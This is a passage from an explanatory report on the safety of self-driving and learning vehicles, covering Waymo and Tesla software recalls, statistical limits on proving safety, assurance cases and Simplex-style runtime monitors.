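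Other road users must also adjust to a fleet whose behaviour keeps changing as it learns. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated human drivers and learning vehicles choosing routes at the same time. They warn that such vehicles may destabilise traffic and lengthen human drivers' journeys. Training the vehicles only in simulation is unreliable because nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes. Training them in a real city could disrupt traffic, and drivers would change their own habits in response. Central control helps the learning settle in some cases, but it requires data about where people are going.

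How much human drivers lose depends partly on what the vehicles' designers reward. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) finds that different strategies affect traffic differently. *RouteRL* (2025) describes a simulation of streets in Cologne in which 100 human drivers learned their routes over 100 days before automated vehicles replaced 40 of them. The automated vehicles arrived faster, and the remaining drivers took longer. However, the researchers had given the vehicles behaviour they call "malicious", so the result doesn't show that an ordinary fleet would do the same.

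Automated vehicles could also improve the traffic around them. In his column, Bershidsky describes research by a team led by Daniel Work of the University of Illinois, who argued that cars able to adjust their speed to avoid stopping would end stop-and-go waves.

### What has happened on real streets

Driverless cars have already gathered where residents didn't want them. Straight Arrow's *Empty Waymo self-driving cars are going in circles in these Atlanta cul-de-sacs* reports that the cars circled for hours. One resident counted about 50 between six and seven in the morning. Somebody then put a children-at-play sign in the road to keep them out, and eight cars got stuck trying to turn around. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026) reports complaints that Waymo cars kept parking on residents' streets at all hours.

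This looks a little like the free street parking in Millard-Ball's study, but there is no evidence that the cars in either city were trying to avoid parking fees or had learned the behaviour. Waymo told Straight Arrow that it had addressed the routing in Atlanta, but did not explain why the cars had gone there.

The Atlanta case shows the first half of the loop on a real street. The cars changed the neighbourhood, residents responded, and the cars then behaved differently. To complete the loop, recordings of those responses would have to change the next driving model. That is possible at Waymo, which trains on recordings from its fleet, but neither news report shows that it happened. The evidence for complete loops, in which a learner's effects on its surroundings change what it learns next, comes from mathematics and simulation. An operator could look for one on the road by using the district-by-district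 comparison suggested earlier for A/B tests and checking how pedestrians and drivers behave in each district before retraining.

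## What have software changes in real fleets shown so far?

Real fleets have already behaved in unintended ways after ordinary software releases. The fullest public record is of Waymo's driverless taxis, some of which began driving past stopped school buses in September 2025. Waymo sent a fix to every car within weeks, but its cars kept passing stopped buses, and a year later US regulators were still investigating why.

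### How a new release sent cars past school buses

When children get on or off an American school bus, the bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. Other drivers must stop and wait, though the rules for wider roads differ between states. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi with no safety operator on board stopped for a school bus in Atlanta, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm.

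A media report about this incident led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week and considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo later explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a maker reports a safety defect. It came about in four steps:

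1. The driving software already had a feature that kept Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. Waymo put it on most of the fleet in mid-September.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
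4. The older feature then moved the car out of the way, even though the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo says the feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release. The fault therefore lay in how the new predictions interacted with the older feature, and a test of the predictions alone might have missed it. Waymo does not disclose whether the new predictions came from a retrained model or from rewritten code, so the case is not clear evidence about the dangers of retraining. The company also does not explain why its checks before release missed the problem.

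Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October, an internal committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. The fix reached the first cars on 5 November and the last on 17 November. Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to recall the software, and the company filed the recall report on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so none had to be taken to a workshop.

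In the same report, Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and said it knew of no collisions. Other incidents may have had other causes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any happened before the summer holidays, the August release cannot have caused them.

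### What happened after the fix

On 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, which had recorded 19 violations, asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day. The district wrote that five incidents had happened in November after Waymo updated its software, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, since Waymo finished installing it only on 17 November. However, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three incidents after that date.

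NHTSA apparently did not yet know what Waymo had done. On 24 November, a week after the last car received the fix, the head of the agency's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix, whether it planned a recall and whether it would stop driving at the times the district had named (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to stop driving at those times.

More violations followed, including one on 19 December, when a bus camera recorded a Waymo car moving through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to the bus. By the time the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, the district had counted 23 violations according to Blad, or 24 according to School Transportation News. The NTSB can recommend improvements but cannot enforce them.

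NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person in Michigan who could advise the car. After a fourth car had passed, the agent answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

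This fault appears to differ from the one in the recall report. The car had stopped correctly and sent the right query to a person, who answered it incorrectly. Fixing the feature for priority vehicles would not have prevented that, although different software could have kept the car waiting while its own cameras showed flashing lights. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of this or the other Austin incidents.

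On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. The agency wrote that it had identified "a large number" of incidents during its earlier investigation, most of which happened after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Opening the query does not mean NHTSA found that the fix had failed, and the query was still open in early December.

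NHTSA has marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing, so the public cannot tell how many incidents that majority represents. The Austin figures do not show such a majority, since the district had counted 19 of the 23 or 24 violations by 20 November. NHTSA's total therefore probably includes later incidents, incidents in other cities or ones that Waymo found itself.

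The incident rate could also have fallen sharply even if most incidents happened after the fix. The fix was complete eight weeks after the first incident that Waymo attributes to the fault, and the query opened nearly 51 weeks after that. If, for illustration, there were 20 incidents before the fix was complete and 21 afterwards, the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to about 0.4, a drop of 83%. School holidays and changes in fleet size complicate the comparison further. The later incidents do show that Waymo had not solved the whole school bus problem by 17 November.

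Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026". That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. The first incident in Waymo's recall report did not lead to a citation.

Waymo has also defended its overall record. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. He later told a local news station that Waymo's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week more safely than people do. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of bus-passing violations in Austin during that school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

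Nobody outside the company can compare the two rates without knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle, and for the rules the software and the remote agents follow when deciding whether a car may pass a stopped bus. Neither the recall report nor the summary of the later query contains the answers.

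### Construction zones and flooded roads

A second kind of fault has also recurred in Waymo's cars after a repair. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of them drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

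Waymo stopped freeway trips again and later recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says the May incidents may have happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June.

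On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The June software had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only where it detected a possible construction zone. Nobody has said publicly whether that limit affected the car's behaviour on Interstate 280.

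California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November after new incidents in construction zones on Route 101. The department said the incidents happened despite the corrections Waymo made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said they caused no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway trips in its other markets. The causes are not public. The June software may have missed part of the old fault, or a new fault may have caused the incidents.

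In a third case, Waymo reduced the risk without first changing how the software drives. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected possibly impassable flood water, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the same day Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. These restrictions may not have been wide enough, since CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

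### Two older Tesla recalls

Two recalls of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta help distinguish a mistake in an update from a decision by the designers. The beta was an earlier test version of the supervised driver assistance system that RDW approved.

In October 2021, Tesla released an update that made some cars give false collision warnings or brake suddenly for no reason. Tesla told NHTSA that the update could interrupt communication between two chips in the car's computer. Drivers reported the problem almost at once, and Tesla withdrew the update and sent out a corrected version within days. The recall covered 11,704 vehicles. Tesla's explanation included no evidence that the cars had learned this behaviour.

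The second recall, in early 2022, covered 53,822 vehicles that could pass through some junctions without stopping at the stop sign. Tesla had intentionally programmed this "rolling stop". A car could do it at up to 5.6 mph if every road into the junction had a stop sign and a low speed limit, and if the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same, but it is illegal. Tesla removed the function with another over-the-air update.

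Tesla's rolling stop and the Waymo school bus fault might look alike to a bystander, since in both cases a car drives on when it should wait, but their causes call for different remedies. Better testing before release might have caught Waymo's fault, but Tesla's designers intended the rolling stop, so the software would have passed any test of whether it worked as designed.

### Where the faults came from

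| Case | Most likely origin | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses, to November 2025 | An update that set off an existing feature | Whether the update involved retraining, and why tests missed the fault |
| Waymo, school buses, after the fix | An incomplete fix, other causes or both; one incident followed a remote agent's wrong answer | The number of incidents and most of their causes |
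| Waymo, construction zones, April and May 2026 | Unclear; the recall covers software back to March 2022 | How long the fault had existed |
| Waymo, freeways, November 2026 | Possibly an incomplete fix | The cause of each incident |
| Waymo, flooded roads, April 2026 | Unclear; the recall also goes back to March 2022 | Whether engineers had chosen to let cars slow down without stopping |
| Tesla, false braking, 2021 | An update | Why tests missed the fault |
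| Tesla, rolling stops, 2022 | The design | How Tesla weighed the traffic law when it approved the function |

None of the companies or regulators attributes any of these faults to a vehicle that changed itself in service. Where Waymo and Tesla give a cause, they blame software they had released. The faults therefore fall under frozen models and updates from the maker, and are not evidence of what online learning or evolutionary adaptation would do on a street. They do show that a company with a release process and a great deal of driving data can still deploy a harmful software change to vehicles on the road.

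In Austin, a school district official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026), "The Waymos were not learning, and that was concerning to us." He said human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise their signals, but any improvement from those data would have reached the cars only in a later release. Avoiding this delay is part of the appeal of letting vehicles learn on the road, but the delay also gives engineers time to discover that a change meant to help at school buses does harm somewhere else.

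Recalls are also a one-sided sample, because a maker files a report only when something has gone wrong, and updates that made the cars safer leave no such record. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, based on the newspaper's analysis of federal data. A fleet's software can improve on average and still develop a new fault around school buses.

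### What shared software does to a fault and its repair

In each of its three recalls, Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles covered had the defect, whereas a worn brake or a tired driver usually affects one car at a time. A large fleet also soon encounters rare situations. If a fault appears once in a million miles, somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 83 years, while a fleet that drives two million miles a week would encounter it twice a week.

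Cars that run the same software can also fail together, as the ITF report warned. Suppose each car had a 1 in 100 chance of mistakenly entering the closed zone near Burlingame. If the cars' errors were independent, the chance of three particular cars all entering would be 1 in a million. But when three cars run the same software and approach the same cones, whatever caused the first car's error will probably cause the same error in the others.

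The same connection makes repair fast. Waymo installed the school bus fix on 3,067 cars in 12 days and restricted the whole fleet on the day a single car drove into flood water. It owns the cars, so it does not have to persuade thousands of owners to install anything. It also introduced the school bus fix gradually, which limits the damage if a fix is faulty. After the installation is complete, though, any problem the fix missed remains in every car.

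A fleet that learned in service could lose much of this advantage. In the invented scooter fleet, a fault in one of 1,000 different policies might affect only a few scooters, so fewer people would be exposed at first. But the company would have to find out which scooters had the fault, and a correction that worked on one policy might fail on another. If checking a correction took 200 test rides per policy, checking it on all 1,000 would take 200,000 rides, compared with 200 for a single shared policy.

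Investigators would also find it harder to trace the cause of a fault in a fleet that keeps adapting. Waymo could identify the first release with the school bus fault and the release meant to fix it, and NHTSA asked for the exact software version on each car at the time of each incident. If every scooter had changed its own parameters since the last release, two scooters with the same version number could behave differently. To know which policy was controlling a scooter during an accident, the company would need a saved copy of that scooter's parameters from the time.

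## Can anyone show that a vehicle that keeps changing is safe?

Driving records alone can't show that a vehicle that keeps changing has a low rate of fatal crashes. These crashes are so rare that even a large fleet needs more than a year of driving to show that its rate is low, and its software can change many times in that period. Records from earlier versions, simulation and a written safety argument can supply some of the missing evidence, provided somebody knows what has changed.

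### How many miles it takes

Suppose a vehicle has a fixed chance p of a fatal crash in each mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If some value of p would make a clean record less than 5% likely, the record rules out that value with 95% confidence. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, the highest rate still compatible with a clean record is:

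upper bound ≈ 3 / n

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. They took the death rate for human drivers as 1.09 per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their report, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher.

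A hypothetical fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would need about 92 weeks to drive 275 million miles. If the company installs new software every Monday, each version drives only 3 million miles. A week without a death then gives an upper bound of about 100 deaths per 100 million miles, 92 times the human rate. The software is probably much safer than that, but one week of driving isn't enough to show it. Real fleets are now about this size. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so Waymo would cover 275 million miles in about 69 weeks.

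Even a safe fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. The chance of no deaths would be 22% for a fleet twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe. After a single death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. The table applies the same formula to them, using human crash rates that Waymo publishes for the cities where it operates. Those rates count vehicles in crashes, while the national figure in the first row counts deaths.

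| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Time for the illustrative fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 92 weeks |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million | 5 weeks |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 4 days |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 2 days |

These figures concern whether a version is safer than human drivers. An operator whose cars are already safer also needs to know whether an update made them worse. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If an update doubled that rate, they would still have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles, or three and a half weeks at its current pace, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

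Injury counts predict deaths only if the ratio of injuries to deaths stays roughly the same, and a new fault can change that ratio. Waymo said nobody was hurt when its cars entered construction zones on Route 101 in California. An injury count would have missed this fault, which could have killed a road worker. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, that overall failure rates leave out much of what matters, including negligent driving and risk that shifts from one group of people to another.

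### What a pooled record can hide

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. They had about 3 of these serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and published the data so that others can check the results.

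The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it combines miles driven on every software and hardware release. Waymo says it still has too few miles to test its effect on deaths separately, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would make each comparison statistically weaker, and that recent miles already make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. Studies of automatic emergency braking often go further and combine systems from different manufacturers. Combining releases is a reasonable way to judge whether Waymo's service has prevented injuries so far. To judge whether a new release is safe, Waymo relies on its release process. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* explains that the past record can't settle that question because any software update, equipment change or move into a new area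 can make old crash data a worse guide to the future.

A bad release may have little effect on the overall injury crash rate. If a new version tripled the rate for its first 4 million miles, it would cause about five extra injury crashes but raise the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. The school bus fault would not have appeared in these figures, because Waymo knew of no collisions that the fault had caused.

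Averages can hide differences between cities in the same way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Across four areas, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had more.

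### When old miles count for a new version

Restarting a safety assessment from zero after every update would throw away useful evidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, object to this practice in IEC 61508, a general safety standard that accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They agree that a small change can make a system much less reliable, but say this is rare. Engineers have long used the records of older machines to judge new ones, mostly for mechanical equipment. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, warn that software makes this harder.

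Salako and colleagues would count evidence from the old version if the assessor has a reason to believe the new version is no worse, and can say how strong that belief is. One good reason is that engineers kept the old system and added an independent monitor that can stop the vehicle, so the new version should fail only where the old one would also have failed. A bug fix is a weaker reason, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. A record from deliberately difficult conditions can also count, because the vehicle should do at least as well in easier ones.

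Retraining a model does not by itself show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. It can change every parameter in the model, including those behind skills that already worked. The planners that Li, Mao and colleagues retrained did not measurably improve, so an assessor would need separate evidence that a retrained version is no worse.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, worked out how much a belief in improvement can achieve. Suppose the assessor is φ confident that the new version is no worse, however good the old one was. The old version has completed an unlimited number of trips without a failure, and the new version has completed n. The assessor can then claim that the new version meets its safety limit with a confidence of at least:

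φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

Here p is the highest acceptable chance of failure per trip, and ε is a stricter target the developers aimed for. Before the new version has made any trips, n is 0 and the formula gives φ. So however long the old version's record is, the guaranteed confidence at that point is no higher than the assessor's prior confidence that the change did no harm. If φ is 90%, p is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000, the new version needs about 830 trips without a failure to raise the guaranteed confidence to 95%.

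If an assessor knows only that newer systems are usually no worse than older ones, and hasn't compared these two versions, more successful trips by the old version can eventually lower the guaranteed confidence in the new one. A near-perfect record suggests that the old version was unusually good, and the new one might not match it.

A smaller record of safe driving counts only partly as evidence once conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer, with unchanged software. They assume that adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and that the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. With 200 failure-free summer situations, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free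 winter situations raises it to about 89.9%. Those winter situations replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They leave software updates to future work, so the example doesn't show how much a car's earlier record should count after retraining.

### What simulation and replayed recordings can add

A simulator can put the old and new versions in exactly the same situations, so a fair comparison needs far fewer tests than one on the road. Li, Mao and colleagues needed only 56 simulated situations to find damage in one of the planners they retrained. After retraining, it failed 19 situations it had previously handled and handled 4 it had previously failed. If gains and losses had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have occurred only about 0.3% of the time.

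Simulation can also include crashes that nobody would stage with real people. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver or the other with its software. According to the company, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Developers could repeat these tests on a new version before release, but the tests cover only crashes that human drivers have already had.

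The results also depend on how closely the test resembles real traffic. In a replayed recording, other road users can't react to what the new version does. Partly for this reason, comparisons with recorded paths did not reveal the damage to some of the planners that Li, Mao and colleagues had retrained. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) similarly argues that the fidelity of the evidence limits which statistical claims about reliability an assessor can justify.

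A simulator may itself be a learned model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that such a simulator's value as evidence depends partly on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system being tested. If the two share an underlying model, as they do at Waymo, a thousand successful simulated trips are weaker evidence than a thousand independent tests.

### What a change does to an assurance case

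An assurance case, or safety case, combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form in which smaller claims, each backed by evidence, support an overall claim. A newer form, Assurance 2.0, also lists possible objections, which the company must answer or accept as remaining risks.

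For the invented scooters, the overall claim might be that they can park themselves without injuring pedestrians. A smaller claim would be that the detector misses very few people, with test results on street images as evidence. An objection might be that the test images included nobody with an umbrella. If the company retrains the detector, the claim stays the same, but the test results come from the old detector, which no scooter uses any more.

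In Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, researchers at the University of York explain why even a little new training data can cause this problem. Developers may not be able to predict how the data will change the model, so current practice requires them to repeat the full assessment. The York team proposes repeating only the parts that the change affects, in three stages:

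1. The developers build the first assurance case and list the assumptions it depends on. They then set up monitors that send an alert if an assumption stops being true.
2. When a monitor sends an alert, or a developer wants to change the model, people assess which parts of the case are affected. They may decide to retrain the model, revise the case or restrict where the vehicle operates.
3. The developers retrain the model if necessary, reassess the affected parts, update the monitors and put the new version into service.

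Picardi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right 87% of the time and meets a certain kind of object once in ten hours, so it makes a mistake about once in 77 hours. If the vehicle began meeting the object every two hours, mistakes would come about once in 15 hours, although no parameter had changed. A monitor that counted these encounters would show that the old assessment no longer applied.

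The original York method, AMLAS, has six stages. The table shows how transfer assurance might divide them if the scooter company retrained its detector on pictures of people with umbrellas.

| Stage | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Scope: what the detector does, and where | Stands, if streets and speeds stay the same |
| Requirements, such as a maximum miss rate | Stands |
| Training and test data | Reassess, because the images are new |
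| Model training | Reassess |
| Testing of the model | Reassess, including for people without umbrellas |
| Use in the complete scooter | Reassess how braking and steering respond to the new detections |

Waymo's school bus fault shows why the last row matters. An assessor could have missed the fault by retesting only the new predictions behind it, without rechecking the safety case for the older feature. Transfer assurance therefore saves work safely only if people can trace a change's effects through the whole vehicle.

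Picardi and colleagues present the method as a concept and don't report a trial of it, though they cite an earlier project that used AMLAS to build a safety case for a neural network that detects wildfires. They limit transfer assurance to offline retraining and expect people, not software, to judge the effect of each change.

### Keeping the argument up to date

A framework for cameras that track the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships automates more of this work. Several neural networks classify each image, and a manager chooses an answer by comparing the networks' confidence. Another component predicts when conditions may push performance below the required minimum, and a monitor compares results with the requirements. If performance falls, another component retrains the networks and updates the manager.

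In simulated tests with changing images, the framework could recognise unfamiliar data and detect when it was no longer performing safely. It also kept the classifier usable in a significantly wider range of conditions. These results are encouraging for systems that continue to learn, but they come from simulated image classification, where errors can't injure anyone.

In other proposals, developers update the assurance case alongside the software. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing each new version with the previous one instead of proving its safety from scratch. Developers would keep dated records of test results, incident trends and release approvals, labelled by version, and make sure they could return to an earlier version.

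In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should write the safety argument while they design the vehicle, and maintain the argument after release. They criticise the common practice of writing it at the end, when developers tend to build it around whatever evidence they already have. They demonstrate their approach with an example argument about what a vehicle should do when it leaves its operational design domain.

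The framework by Chen and colleagues also covers the period after release. One of the researchers works at Wayve, a British self-driving company, and the case study covers the development of a self-driving vehicle controlled by one end-to-end model. This makes the study closer to commercial practice than a purely invented example, but it tests a way of organising a safety argument, not whether the vehicle has fewer crashes. Chen and colleagues warn that updating such arguments by hand is slow and prone to inconsistencies, especially when a system changes quickly. They propose templates that could later supply data to automated tools.

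Waymo says it already uses a safety case in a commercial service and that its approval process has been independently analysed. But its cars receive finished releases, so this does not test whether the approach would work for cars that learn while driving. The wider field is less advanced. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". It reports on CERTAIN, an EU project developing a monitoring and reporting system for vehicles already on the road. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still lists certification over a system's whole life as a research challenge.

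### When every vehicle becomes its own version

Frequent releases make testing harder, but each release stays fixed, so testers can run it as often as they like and every vehicle that uses it adds to the same record. Online learning removes both advantages. If each of the 3,000 vehicles in the illustrative fleet develops its own policy, each policy drives only 1,000 miles a week. At that rate, a policy would need about 5,300 years to drive 275 million miles, even if it stopped changing.

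The record becomes almost meaningless if the policy changes every hour. At 20 mph, each version would drive only 20 miles, and a clean record over that distance can't rule out a failure every seven miles. The company could save a version and test it in simulation, but the vehicle would be running a different version by the time the results arrived.

An assessor could instead study the learning method, which may stay fixed while the parameters change. Suppose all 3,000 vehicles learned for a year, and thorough tests at the end found none that had become dangerous. The 3/n formula would then put the share of vehicles that become dangerous within a year below about 0.1%. This is useful evidence, but it assumes that the vehicles' histories are independent. Vehicles in the same city go through the same winter and may learn the same mistake. The result also would not cover a second year. One of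 the learning methods that Press, Schneider and colleagues tested improved at first and then declined, so good early results could come just before a decline.

If the company reset each vehicle to its tested parameters every night, the assurance case would have to cover only one day of learning. The company would still have to show that no plausible day could make the policy dangerous, even if someone deliberately staged misleading scenes. It would also lose anything useful the vehicles had learned, unless it tested those changes and released them in the ordinary way.

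Human review doesn't scale to this many versions. If each change took an assessor an hour to judge, and all 1,000 hypothetical scooters changed every night, the company would need 125 assessors working eight-hour days. Transfer assurance excludes online learning, and Chen and colleagues note that AMLAS does not fully deal with it either.

A more promising approach is to keep part of the vehicle fixed. If a runtime monitor never learns and can always stop the scooter in time, engineers can test it once and reuse the evidence while the policy changes. In the assurance case, they would then need to show that the monitor can handle whatever the policy does, including behaviour that emerges after the monitor was tested.

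## How can engineers limit what a learning vehicle may do?

Engineers can set limits that a learning policy cannot alter. Some limits block or replace dangerous commands, whatever the policy has learned. Others control which new parameters reach a vehicle, and how quickly. Both kinds work best against dangers that someone can describe in advance, such as driving too fast beside a pedestrian.

### A simple controller that can take over

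Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to try out complex new control software on machines where a failure could be dangerous, and to update such software while the machine was running. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

1. A high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, normally runs the machine. Nobody has shown that it is safe.
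2. A safe controller can do much less, perhaps only brake to a halt, but it is simple enough for engineers to analyse.
3. A runtime monitor decides which controller's commands reach the motors.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough to prevent an accident. A scooter that travels at 2 metres per second, reacts after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1.4 metres to stop. If the monitor switches only when a pedestrian is one metre away, the scooter will hit them even if the safe controller works perfectly. The design in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) therefore switches if the policy's next action would lead to a state from which the safe controller could no longer guarantee safety.

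Deciding when to switch to the safe controller is harder in traffic. The method in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) repeatedly calculates everywhere the car could be within a short time, and switches if that area overlaps an obstacle or the area another vehicle could reach. These calculations can be too much for a vehicle's processor. In complex cases it is also hard to write equations that cover every unsafe situation, so Nesti's team gave its small rover simpler limits on speed and distance from obstacles. In tests on the rover and on a balancing pendulum, the safe controller prevented failures that the learned component would have caused.

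The arrangement has drawbacks. Switching back and forth can make a machine unstable, communication between the parts adds delay, and a cautious monitor often stops a policy that would have done no harm.

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, applied the idea to a controller that keeps learning on the real machine. Their monitor combines several measurements into one number, which must stay below 1. In a simplified version with two measurements, it would be:

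(height error / its limit)² + (speed error / its limit)² < 1

If both errors reach 60% of their limits, the total is 0.72. This exceeds a switching threshold of 0.7, so the safe controller takes over, even though neither error is close to its own limit. It keeps control for a set number of steps and steers the machine back towards the middle of the safe range. Its actions also replace the learner's unsafe ones in the training data.

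Cao's team tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a real four-legged robot. They say it keeps the machine safe at every stage, even if the learning never succeeds. That guarantee depends on safety conditions people wrote beforehand and on a physics model of the machine, which does not cover events such as a child running into the robot's path.

If the monitor always overrides the policy's dangerous actions and the score doesn't fall, training doesn't discourage those actions. *Neural Simplex Architecture* gives them a heavy penalty and uses them as training examples.

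### An inequality that every command must satisfy

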